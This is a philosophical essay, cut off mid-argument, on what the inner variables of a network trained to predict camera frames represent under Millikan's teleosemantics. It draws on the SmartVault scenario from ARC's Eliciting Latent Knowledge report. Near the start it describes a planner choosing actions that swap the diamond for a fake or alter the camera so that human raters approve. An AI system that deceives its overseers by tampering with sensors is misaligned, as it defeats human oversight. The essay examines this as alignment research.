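# What a neural network trained to predict camera frames represents, according to consumer-based teleosemantics

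## A camera, a diamond and the question of what an inner variable is about

Consumer-based teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan set out in 1984, is a theory of what inner states are about. It holds that a state represents whatever must be true for the mechanisms that use the state to do the job they were selected for. It is one of the teleological theories, which explain representation in terms of function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood.

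Most of this literature concerns animals and people, but artificial neural networks raise the same question. A network that learns to predict video computes many intermediate quantities, and some of them may vary with things in front of the camera. One open problem in AI safety depends on whether such quantities are about those things or about the video.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced that problem with a toy scenario. A diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the machinery against a skilled robber, and so leaves that to an AI system.

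The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes in the frames (single images) the camera has recorded so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A planner uses the predictor to get a forecast for each of many action sequences, then executes the sequence whose forecast is rated best. The ratings come from another model, which learns to imitate people's ratings of predicted videos so that the planner does not have to wait for a person to watch every clip.

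This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions. A sequence may involve thousands of small adjustments that no human could follow, but the owner can still look at the predicted video and see a diamond on its pedestal. Relying on the video is also the design's weakness. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake, and others interfere with the camera so that it shows a diamond in an empty room. The predictor can work correctly and accurately forecast that the camera will show a diamond, in which case the raters approve the sequence and the planner goes ahead.

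More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them, but doubt that extra sensors will work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather extract the missing fact from the predictor itself, for instance by adding a second output that answers questions about the room. That plan assumes that something inside the predictor is about the room.

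### Inside the predictor

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first inferring what is going on and then extracting a video, though they add that a real model need not divide up this way. The picture is still useful for defining terms. An inner variable is a quantity that the network computes partway through and that later layers use, such as the activation of one unit or a direction in activation space. The decoder is the later part of the network, which turns inner variables into a predicted frame.

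Training reduces a number called the loss, here the mismatch between predicted and recorded frames. Write *z* for the inner variables, *D* for the decoder, *f* for the frame that the camera went on to record and *d* for some measure of the difference between two images, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. Then

loss = average over recorded episodes of *d*(*D*(*z*), *f*)

and training nudges every weight in the network in whatever direction makes this smaller. The diamond does not appear in the formula. It can affect the loss only by affecting what the camera records.

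Suppose that researchers open up a trained predictor and find an inner variable, V, that is high in ordinary episodes when the diamond is going to be on its pedestal and low when it is going to be gone. They would be tempted to label it "diamond present". But in ordinary episodes the camera shows a diamond when there is one, so V is also high when the coming frame will show a diamond, and "the frame shows a diamond" fits it just as well. The two labels give V different contents. The content of a representation is what it says is the case, and so what would make it true or false, and there are circumstances in which one of these contents is true while the other is false:

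| What happens in the vault | "Diamond present" | "The frame shows a diamond" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond safe, camera working | true | true |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | false | false |
| Diamond swapped for a good fake | false | true |
| Diamond stolen, camera altered to show it | false | true |
| Diamond safe, lens covered | true | false |

An owner who no longer trusts the video might rank plans by V instead. Suppose V is high for a plan that involves altering the camera. If V means that the frame shows a diamond, V is correct, and ranking by it gives the owner no more information than the camera would. If V means that the diamond is present, V is wrong, and the owner has found an error that more training or a better network might remove. The activations are the same on both readings, but the diagnosis differs, and so does what the owner should expect V to do in cases no one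 has checked.

The label is useful because the owner can't measure V in every row of the table. The two contents differ only in rows where the video doesn't match the room, and when tampering is good enough, nobody can tell from outside the predictor that an episode belongs in one of those rows. The owner therefore has to extrapolate from ordinary episodes, and a claim about content is in part a claim about which extrapolation is right. Somebody who had measured V in every row would already know how it behaves, and for them, whether to call the odd cases errors would arguably be a matter of taste.

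Christiano and colleagues give a more exact version of their scenario, in which it is easy to overlook the question of what the inner variables are about. They set it in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Observers in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1000-by-1000 block. The predictor holds a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid and discards the histories that don't fit the counts so far. An output stage then draws one of the remaining histories and reads the next counts off it. The inner variables are plainly about cells, but that is because the scenario stipulates that the predictor has learned what its world is made of, and because the sample code names the relevant variable a cell trajectory, whereas the variables in a trained network come without names.

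*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In a footnote to the full report, Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what such a mapping should do, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that each model has some real correspondence to the world, so a good translation would go from one model to the world and from there to the other model. They list a better philosophical understanding of that correspondence, which a theory of content is meant to provide, as one possible approach to the problem, though they doubt it is necessary.

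### Why correlation does not settle it

The obvious way to find out what V is about is to check what it correlates with, and much of machine learning does this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) surveyed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the loosest usage, an inner state represents anything it carries information about, so a hidden layer represents the network's input because it depends on that input. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) defend this as a perfectly good engineering notion, but they object to using it to support claims about what a model represents in the sense that philosophers care about.

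One trouble with the step is that information runs both ways. The usual measure, the mutual information between V and some condition X, is

I(V; X) = Σ P(*v*, *x*) log [ P(*v*, *x*) / (P(*v*) P(*x*)) ]

where the sum runs over the possible values of each. Exchanging V and X leaves the number as it was. Aboutness does not work like that: a thermometer reading is about the temperature of the room, and the temperature of the room is not about the thermometer. Baker and colleagues draw the consequence that on the loosest usage causes represent their effects just as much as effects represent their causes.

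The rule that a state represents whatever causes it gives representation a direction, but it also makes misrepresentation impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The person misrepresents the paper by using a representation of a cat when no cat is there. Under the causal rule, that representation would also stand for the paper, because the paper caused it, and so it would be correct.

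The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. A state in an animal's brain, or in an image classifier, might fire for horses and also for cows on dark nights. Suppose horses cause 980 of a thousand firings and cows cause the other 20. Given that the state fires, the probability of a horse is 0.98, and the probability of a horse-or-cow-at-night is 1. If the state also fires every time one or the other turns up, nothing can share more information with it than that disjunction does. So if a state means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "horse or cow at night" and has never been wrong. The record of firings is compatible with that double meaning, but also with the state meaning "horse" and being mistaken in bad light.

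Most people feel that "horse or cow at night" is a contrived thing to represent, and hope that some principle will exclude it. The corresponding disjunction in the vault example can't be dismissed as contrived. If V is high both when the diamond is there and when a fake or an altered camera makes it look as if it were, then V's best correlate is a disjunction of diamonds, fakes and altered cameras. All of these affect the predictor through the frame, so the disjunction has a short and natural name, "the frame shows a diamond".

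A common repair is to count only causes that operate under favourable conditions, such as those in which the state was learned. If the animal learned its horse state in daylight, cows that trigger it in poor light no longer count. This doesn't help in the vault case. If no one tampered with the camera during training, the diamond and its image appeared together in every episode, so those episodes cannot favour one over the other. If tampering did occur, the loss favoured whatever matched the frame.

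Philosophers distinguish the proximal causes of a state, which lie near it on the causal chain, from the distal ones further out. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, proved that probabilities alone have great difficulty in picking out a distal cause. Take the simple case in which V registers what the camera is already showing. Let X be the diamond's being on the pedestal, F the frame's showing a diamond and B the variable's being high. The diamond affects V only through the frame, so F screens off X from B: once F is known, X makes no further difference to the probability of B. It follows that

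P(B | X) = P(F | X) · P(B | F) + P(not-F | X) · P(B | not-F)

which is a weighted average of P(B | F) and the smaller number P(B | not-F). As long as the camera sometimes misses a diamond that is there, the average falls short of P(B | F). If the camera catches the diamond 98 per cent of the time, and V is high for 95 per cent of diamond frames and 2 per cent of the others, then P(B | X) is about 0.931 and P(B | F) is 0.95. The frame wins, and better figures for the camera only narrow the gap.

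Roche and Sober tested eight simple theories of this kind, and 240 combinations of them, against both problems. Several can prefer "horse" to the disjunction for suitably chosen probabilities, and a few can prefer the distal cause to the proximal one, but none can do both. Versions built on statistical correlation or mutual information also fail, because they cannot pick out the distal cause. One theory did pass, using an unusual measure that squares the probabilities before comparing them, but it fails once one adds the modest requirement that horses and cows should each make the state more likely to fire. Roche and Sober do not think this rules out the purely probabilistic approach, but it does mean that a theory on which V is about the diamond needs either something besides statistics or a much more sophisticated statistic.

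When V concerns a frame that the camera has yet to record, neither that frame nor the diamond's future position can have caused V. Roche and Sober note that causal theories exclude contents about the future from the start. Suppose we relax that rule and use correlation alone. The causal order is now different, since the past shapes both V and where the diamond will be, and the diamond's position then shapes the frame. If no one has touched the camera and it adds only random noise of its own, V may well carry more information about where the diamond will be than about whether the frame will show it. Once the planned actions include altering the camera, they affect the frame by a route that bypasses the diamond, and this advantage can disappear. Correlation is therefore a poor basis for saying what V means, because the result depends on which frame one asks about and on how much tampering the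 sample contains.

### What comes in and what goes out

An account of what a state represents can appeal to how the state comes about, as correlation accounts do, or to what the state then causes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this distinction to sort the principles philosophers have proposed for fixing content. Information principles tie what a state represents to what it correlates with upstream, under suitable conditions. Use principles tie it to what the state does downstream, so that, roughly, a state represents cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats.

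To apply an information principle, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's activations. To apply a use principle, they change the activations and observe how the output changes. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind of principle gives a complete theory. On this view, information principles work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts like democracy, while use principles handle abstract concepts better but often don't determine which of several contents a representation has.

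Landau and Keren also think that what a variable represents depends partly on its function and downstream use, and they give a practical reason for distrusting correlations. They cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations between a model's activations and any given property grows with the size of the model. A large enough predictor might well contain variables that correlate with the diamond by chance and that the decoder ignores.

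Baker and colleagues describe a notion of representation that falls between bare information and actual use, on which a state represents the information it carries that the system could use for a given task. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a region of the brain that responds to faces, responds in the same way to outlets. Judged only by the information it carries, it represents faces-or-outlets and makes no mistake. If a researcher assumes that its task is to pick out other people, the response to an outlet counts as an error. That verdict depends on the assumption, and Baker and colleagues grant that nothing at this level settles a disagreement about what the task is. This disagreement is the central issue for the vault, because a high V in an empty vault is a mistake if the predictor's task is described as keeping track of the room, but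 correct if it is described as predicting video.

Looking at how a system actually uses a state leaves less of this to the researcher's choice. Electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see something like faces, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces in particular, so the area plays a causal role in face perception. But a causal role does not always determine a single content. Baker and colleagues mention that biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls its strike at prey, and that the content of those states is still in dispute. Similarly, if someone raised V by hand and a diamond appeared in the predicted frame, that would show that the decoder uses V, but not whether it uses V as a description of the room or as an instruction for drawing the picture, since both uses would produce the same image.

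Language models raise the same puzzle, since their basic training rewards them for predicting text. Chalmers asks whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He finds the question tricky but thinks they can represent at least the structure of the world. By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues on teleosemantic grounds that the features of a language model with only basic training represent statistics of which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

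In ordinary perception, a state seems to represent objects out in the world because of how it is used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object some way off rather than the light coming from it or the pattern on your retina, since otherwise you would not try to walk over and sit down. An animal's representations are about distal things because the mechanisms that use them need distal things, such as a seat that holds its weight or food that nourishes it. Training, however, rewards a predictor's inner variables only for helping to match camera frames. If the camera's frame shows a diamond, a predicted frame with a diamond in it matches just as well when the room is empty.

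## Millikan's theory of content from use

Millikan's theory extends the point about seeing a chair to any sign that one mechanism makes and another uses, including signs in creatures too simple to have beliefs. It starts from an account of function in which a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Millikan explains false representation as a failure of this kind.

### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function and thumping isn't, because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, and that is why there are still hearts. Millikan calls an effect of this sort a proper function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition in two parts. An item A has the proper function F if one of these conditions holds:

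1. A is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, thanks partly to features that A shares with them through the copying, and A exists because they did F.
2. A is the product of a device that has the function F in its circumstances, and that normally does F by producing items like A.

Hearts and instinctive behaviours meet the first condition. Copying need not be genetic, so Millikan also applies the definition to words, customs and learned behaviour. The second condition covers things that have never existed before. A mechanism in a chameleon's skin hides the animal by matching its colour to the background. Today's pattern may be one that no chameleon has ever had, but it still has the function of hiding this chameleon, because the mechanism performs its own function by producing such patterns. Many representations are new in the same way. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*,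 mentions the belief that persimmons cure mumps, which can have a proper function even if nobody has held it before.

Neither condition requires that A be able to do F now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that won't open any can is still for opening cans. The philosopher Robert Cummins defends a different notion, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. By this definition, clouds have the function of making rain within the water cycle, and a heart that cannot pump doesn't have the function of pumping. Millikan finds this notion useful for explaining how systems work, but thinks it leaves out purpose, and therefore the possibility that a part fails to serve its purpose.

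Because Millikan ties function to history, she accepts that if stray molecules happened to come together as an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function and its eyes would not be for seeing. Many people find that absurd. Millikan answers that her definition is a theory of what functions turn out to be, as "H2O" is a theory of what water turns out to be, so it doesn't have to agree with everybody's first reaction to an imaginary case. She also argues that in the real world, nothing as intricate as a working heart lacks the right history.

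An item may also fail to perform its function far more often than it succeeds. The eyeblink reflex occurs whenever something comes too close to the eye, perhaps many times for each time it keeps anything out. The reflex has persisted because of those rare successes, so they determine its function.

### From function to content

Millikan uses the term "Normal explanation" for an account of how a trait has managed to perform its function, with a capital N to distinguish it from what is merely usual. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses the heart to show that such explanations vary in detail. The least detailed one includes an oxygen supply, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. A fuller one adds where the impulses come from, and a complete one would include even the constancy of gravity. Normal conditions are the circumstances that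 a Normal explanation has to include, and they can be very rare. For example, hardly any sperm cells meet an ovum, which they must do to perform their function.

A sign involves two mechanisms that work together, a producer and a consumer. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The producer is the slapping beaver, or the mechanism inside it that generates the slap. The consumer is the mechanism in the other beavers that turns the sound into a dive, and its function is to get them away from danger. The slap therefore represents danger, because any explanation of how the consumer has performed this function must mention that danger was present when the slap came. When there was no danger, diving only wasted time and energy.

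Artiga states the general rule. Write P for the producer, C for the consumer, R for the sign and S for a state of affairs. Then R represents S if and only if

- P has the function of helping C by producing R when S obtains, and
- C has the function of bringing about some effect E, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how C has brought about E mentions S.

This rule doesn't require S to cause R, or R to be a reliable sign of S. Suppose that a beaver loses one unit of feeding when it dives, and that ignoring a real predator does it a hundred units of harm. If diving always prevents that harm, a beaver does better to dive whenever the chance of danger, given a slap, is above 1 in 100. Slaps could then be false alarms 19 times out of 20 and beavers would still benefit from heeding them. A theory on which a signal represents whatever it best correlates with would have trouble explaining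 how such a slap could mean danger. On Millikan's theory, the slap still means danger and the 19 false alarms are false representations, because the one dive in 20 that avoids a real predator explains why beavers still respond to slaps.

The beavers also needed oxygen to flee, so it is fair to ask why the slap doesn't represent oxygen as well as danger. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain that Millikan excludes oxygen by means of a mapping rule, which pairs each possible sign in a system with a possible state of affairs. The rule for slaps pairs each slap with danger at the same time and place. It doesn't include oxygen, because when and where beavers slap has nothing to do with oxygen.

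Honeybees have a richer system. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the dance determines which direction and how far the watching bees fly. If the bee waggles straight up, the others fly towards the sun; if it waggles horizontally, they fly with the sun to one side. Changes in the dance correspond one to one to changes in the position of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun. This correspondence also gives a meaning to dances that no bee has performed before.

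Millikan (2000), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, compares this to the mathematical sense of "representation", in which one structure represents another if a one-to-one mapping between them preserves their relations. But such mappings are easy to find, since three signs can be paired with three situations in six ways, and mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that the existence of such a mapping is too weak a condition for Millikan's purposes. In the bees' case, evolutionary history determines which mapping is right. It is the one that had to hold for the watching bees to reach nectar in the way that explains why bees still watch dances.

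### Why the content is out in the world

The same rule applies when a sign's producer and consumer are parts of a single organism. Philosophers have mostly debated the cases of frogs, which flick their tongues at anything small, dark and moving, and bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets called magnetosomes.

| Sign | Producer | Consumer | Consumer's task | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
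| A beaver's tail slap | The slapping beaver | Beavers within earshot | Escaping danger | Danger here, now |
| A state of a frog's visual system | The frog's eye and visual pathway | The prey-catching system | Feeding the frog | Frog food there, now |
| The pull of a bacterium's magnetosomes | The magnetosomes | The parts that propel the bacterium | Reaching water in which it can live | Water low in oxygen that way |

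A fly reflects light, the light forms a small dark image on the frog's retina, and the image sets off activity in the optic nerve. Each step carries information about the fly, so a theory based on causes or correlations needs a way to choose among them. Millikan chooses by looking at the consumer's task. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed earlier frogs, and a shadow on the retina is not food. The strike helped keep such systems in existence only when there was food where the tongue landed.

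The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this excludes the retina. A frog ordinarily cannot find a fly unless light reaches its eye and forms an image. So the image was arguably just as necessary as the food to every past meal, and the Normal explanation would have to mention both.

In an argument that Millikan uses for another purpose, as Ryder and colleagues report it, someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and by luck he is. Whatever uses this belief will work just as well as if the evidence had been good. Similarly, suppose that a frog's optic nerve misfires in the dark while a fly happens to be hovering in the right spot. The frog catches and eats the fly even though there is no image. If there is a perfect image but no fly, the frog goes hungry. The image therefore helps explain how the producer usually gets its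 signs right, but an explanation of how a strike leads to a meal can leave out the image and must include the fly.

This answer seems good for the frog, provided that we can distinguish the two explanations. It depends on the consumer having a task that the retinal image cannot accomplish by itself. If the frog's prey-catching system had lasted because of some benefit that the image alone could supply, then by the same reasoning the content would include the image and not the fly.

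The philosopher Fred Dretske brought magnetosomes into the debate in 1986. He described ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. Magnetosomes, the magnets inside these bacteria, line up with the local magnetic field and lead them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up instead, where oxygen kills them. Dretske was looking for a natural case of misrepresentation and at first thought this was one. But one can equally well describe the magnetosomes as indicating the direction of local magnetic north, in which case they are still accurate, because the bar magnet has changed that direction.

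Looking at how the bacterium uses the sign removes the ambiguity. Swimming north helped a bacterium only where north led away from oxygen. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out that this is far from a causal theory, since the sign is about oxygen even though oxygen has no effect on which way the magnetosomes point. The bacteria near the bar magnet are relying on a false sign.

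Contents of this sort depend on biological findings, which can change. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation* (April 2026) reports that some of these bacteria need a little oxygen, and that their magnets help them hover in the layer between oxygen-rich water above and oxygen-poor water below. For them, the content would have to be something like "the right amount of oxygen along this line". Arash Komeili, a Berkeley biologist who studies magnetosomes, says it is only the best available guess that the magnetic field is a useful guide for navigation. If that guess turned out to be wrong, a follower of Millikan would have to revise the content too, even though nobody had learned anything new about how the magnets respond to the field.

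### Signs that describe and direct at once

A grocery list can be a record of what is in the bag or an instruction about what to put there. If the list and the bag don't match, the list is wrong in the first case and the bag's contents are wrong in the second. Millikan takes this example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and uses it to distinguish descriptive representations, such as beliefs, from directive ones, such as desires. A directive representation's function is to guide its consumer to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation gets its content from the conditions under which its consumer succeeds.

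Simple signals have both directive and descriptive content. When a hen finds food, it calls, and its chicks run over and eat. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has a directive content, roughly "come here and eat". Running over benefits the chicks only if there is food where the hen is, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan calls signs like this pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. Beaver tail slaps and bee dances are other examples.

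A pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief joined to a desire. An animal with separate beliefs and desires has to combine them by some kind of inference before it can act, and the chicks presumably don't do this. The call directly causes them to run, and where they run varies with where the food is.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls show how far the response to a signal determines its descriptive content. Vervets run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which that reaction would help the monkey survive. Running up a tree helps a monkey survive when there is a leopard, so the call that triggers this response is about leopards.

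Artiga objects that Millikan's theory seems to make every representation a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that directs as well as describes. In the theory, a sign directs whatever effect it is supposed to make its consumer produce, and a consumer must, by definition, have some effect to produce. Even an ordinary belief about where the umbrella is would then direct as well as describe, and Millikan's distinction between simple signals and more sophisticated states would disappear. Artiga leaves open whether to give up pushmi-pullyu representations or to revise the theory around them. Neither choice affects the descriptive half of the account, because a separate rule determines what a sign describes.

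### Starting from the producer instead

Other philosophers agree that function determines content, but they appeal to the function of the system that produces the representation. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. It represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can misrepresent because it may acquire that function in one environment and then occur in another without the condition. In a related view, Karen Neander holds that sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states.

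Producer-based and consumer-based theories disagree about what a frog represents when an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past it and it shoots out its tongue. If content depends on the function of the visual system, and that function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, the frog has represented the pellet correctly, even though its response harms it. If content depends on what the prey-catching system needs, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food. Producer-based theories also need a further rule to explain why the frog represents the pellet or the fly rather than the retinal image, since the visual system responds to both the image and the object.

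Millikan has two main objections to the producer-based approach. The first is that a belief can be true by accident, like the lucky belief about Dennett, and still serve its consumer equally well, so selection should favour producers of true representations however they arrive at them. The second is that a thing's function must be something it can bring about, and no single visual system can bring about a correlation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, Millikan's eyes cannot have the function of ensuring that your visual system signals red only when something red is present. Signs that work properly do usually carry information, but that is not their function, just as thumping is not the function of a heart.

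The second complaint counts against functions that involve correlations across a whole population. It is weaker against Neander's functions, because each animal's visual system can itself respond to a particular fly by going into a particular state.

Shea has proposed a compromise that keeps Millikan's consumers but also requires simple representations to carry correlational information about what they represent. In a 2007 reply, Millikan says her own approach determines a sign's content only from the historically normal conditions for the success of its uses, without reference to what causes the sign or what information it carries.

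### Does use put too much into content?

Critics commonly object that this method attributes implausibly rich representations to simple creatures. Bergman (2021) distinguishes this objection from the complaint that a theory does not determine a single content. Critics have made both complaints about the frog.

Neander and the philosopher Peter Schulte argue that "frog food" is the wrong content for scientific purposes. Researchers explain vision as the processing of information about visible features, such as size, shape and motion, and they hold that a visual system represents invisible properties, such as being nutritious, only after it has represented visible ones. If the frog's visual state represents only food, the account seems to leave out the stage at which the frog represents something small, dark and moving, which is the stage a neuroscientist would be trying to explain.

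The theory may also assign content that is too specific. Striking at an infected fly, or with a crow nearby, could have left an ancestral frog sick or dead, so the frog's visual state seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can partly answer this with the mapping rule, since the frog's visual states don't vary with the movements of crows in any way that the tongue uses. The rule helps less with infection, because infection is a condition of the fly that the state is about.

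Paul Pietroski makes the objection more vivid with imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. The mutants enjoy the sensation and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way", although a modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. It would be more natural to say that the state represents red, since the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted among a crowd of snorf.

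Millikan accepts that the state means "fewer snorf this way". She replies that people already attribute contents of this kind. A tortoise can presumably think that there is food in some direction, even though its eyes cannot detect nutritional value as such, so what a state represents can differ from the properties that trigger it. According to Ryder and colleagues, she also replies that Pietroski's story attributes to the whole animal a content that belongs only to one of its subsystems. A state inside the kimu can be about snorf without the kimu having thoughts about them.

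This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but the red flag case is still awkward. We can predict what the kimu will do there by saying that it likes red. Saying that its inner state means there are fewer snorf this way predicts the same behaviour only if we add that red triggers the state, and then most of the explanation comes from the kimu's response to red. The content Millikan assigns to the state explains why kimu have it at all.

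The complaint about unsettled content is that evolution gives no reason to prefer "fly" over "small dark thing" as the content of the state that makes a frog strike. Nearly every small dark moving thing where frogs hunt is a fly, so a frog that strikes at such things will usually get a meal. We can therefore explain its success without mentioning food in the content.

In 2020 Millikan answered that this explanation is statistical, whereas a Normal explanation has to be causal. If a frog strikes at a hundred small dark things, of which 95 are flies and five are pellets, the statistics correctly predict about 95 meals. But each of those meals nourished the frog because it was food, and the pellets, which were just as small and dark, did not nourish it. Millikan also thinks that the argument confuses malfunctioning with failing because the right conditions are absent. A tongue that brings in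 a pellet has not malfunctioned, since it did everything a tongue should do and only the conditions it relies on were missing.

Millikan (2024) devoted a paper to the frog, *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*. Her point about causes convincingly answers the complaint that content is unsettled, because a fly's smallness and darkness play no part in digestion. It is a weaker reply to Neander and Schulte, who want to explain how a frog's visual system gets from a pattern of light to a strike. The fly's nutritional value makes no difference until after the tongue has brought the fly in.

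## Whether a trained network has functions and consumers at all

Millikan's treatment of the frog relies on natural selection having shaped the frog's ancestors and on the frog's prey-catching system, which uses signals from the eye. A predictor has no ancestors in the ordinary sense and doesn't catch prey. Her theory can assign content to V only if training can give a network's parts functions and something counts as V's consumer.

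### Training and natural selection

Defenders of teleological theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, usually trace functions to natural selection or to "some other similar process". The candidate here is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. At each step the training program runs the network on some recorded episodes, computes the loss L, and changes every weight *w* by the rule

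new *w* = old *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

where ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and η is a small positive number, the learning rate. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the weight goes down, and if raising it would lower the loss, the weight goes up.

Some weights lie upstream of the decoder and affect the predicted frame *p* only through V. For these the program uses the chain rule:

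∂L/∂*w* = (∂L/∂*p*) · (∂*p*/∂V) · (∂V/∂*w*)

Suppose a frame has a single pixel, V is *w* times an input *x* from earlier frames, and the decoder multiplies V by a number *a*. With *x* = 1, *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the predicted brightness is 1.0. If the camera records 1.6, the squared error is 0.36. The three factors of the gradient are −1.2, 2 and 1, so their product is −2.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* from 0.5 to 0.74. With *a* held fixed, the same input would give a prediction of 1.48 and an error of about 0.014.

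The middle factor matters most for a theory of function, since it means that *w* changed because of V's effect on the prediction. If the decoder had ignored V, with *a* at zero, the product would have been zero and *w* would have stayed at 0.5, however closely V followed the diamond.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training by gradient descent is enough like natural selection for a teleological theory to apply. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to stay, as do traits that help an animal reproduce, and a weight configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. They consider the objection that mutations are random while gradient descent always moves weights towards lower loss, but reply that the difference seems irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems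 right, since a breeder who could choose mutations instead of waiting for them would still be selecting.

Two other differences between training and natural selection are more troublesome. Natural selection works on a population whose members leave different numbers of copies, whereas a training run usually has one network, which doesn't reproduce. We could count the network after each step as an altered copy of the one before it, but then every generation has a single member, whose rivals are hypothetical. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have improved the score. The check is done with calculus, without running the altered networks. A strict follower of Millikan could therefore object that hearts exist because of what earlier hearts did, while a weight has its value because of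 what slightly different weights would have done.

Developers often train several networks, keep the one that does best on fresh data and copy its weights to other machines. This is selection in the textbook sense, though it operates on whole networks.

The philosopher Justin Garson defends a broader theory of function that doesn't require copying. Synapses don't reproduce, but a developing brain keeps some and eliminates others, and Garson holds that this differential retention can give a surviving synapse the function of doing whatever caused it to be kept. He also requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Without that requirement, the theory would wrongly imply that the hardness of beach pebbles has the function of resisting waves, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones.

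Training can meet both conditions inside the network. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one in 10,000, a weight that does nothing useful falls to about 37 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1 per cent after 50,000. A weight stays large only if its effect on the predictions keeps pushing it back up. Inner variables also compete, because one that does a job first reduces the chances that another will acquire it. Suppose that the decoder adds two variables, U and V, to predict a pixel whose true value is 1.6. While both are at zero, ∂L/∂U is −3.2. If V reaches 1.5 while U is still at zero, ∂L/∂U is −0.2, so training pushes U only a sixteenth as hard as before.

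So V can have a function on Garson's theory. It is less clear whether V meets Millikan's first condition as worded, but she extends that condition to learned behaviour, in which an animal repeats what worked before. A weight that persists because it has worked is a close analogue.

Several philosophers now take this view of training or something like it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model's inner states can be about the world beyond text. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, lists their paper among the works that appeal to functions of this historical kind, but favors functions that come from the purposes of designers and users.

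Cappelen and Dever use function to explain how a credit-scoring program's output could describe an applicant as high risk, rather than merely mention the applicant and the property. They list three possible sources of function: the designers' intentions, whatever corresponds to survival for the system itself, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't commit to one, but suggest choosing whichever would give interpreters the most knowledge, and say that the answer is far from obvious. Survival is the closest of the three to the argument from training, if what survives is a pattern of weights.

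### Whether one variable can have a function of its own

A critic could accept all this for the network but deny it for V. The loss is one number for the entire prediction, and each training step changes millions of weights together, so perhaps training gives the network as a whole the function of predicting frames but gives its parts no functions.

Natural selection has the same feature, since animals live or die whole, and hearts still have a function. In training, moreover, the program calculates each part's contribution separately. When a weight feeds several inner variables *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the chain rule becomes a sum:

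∂L/∂*w* = Σ (∂L/∂*z*ⱼ) · (∂*z*ⱼ/∂*w*)

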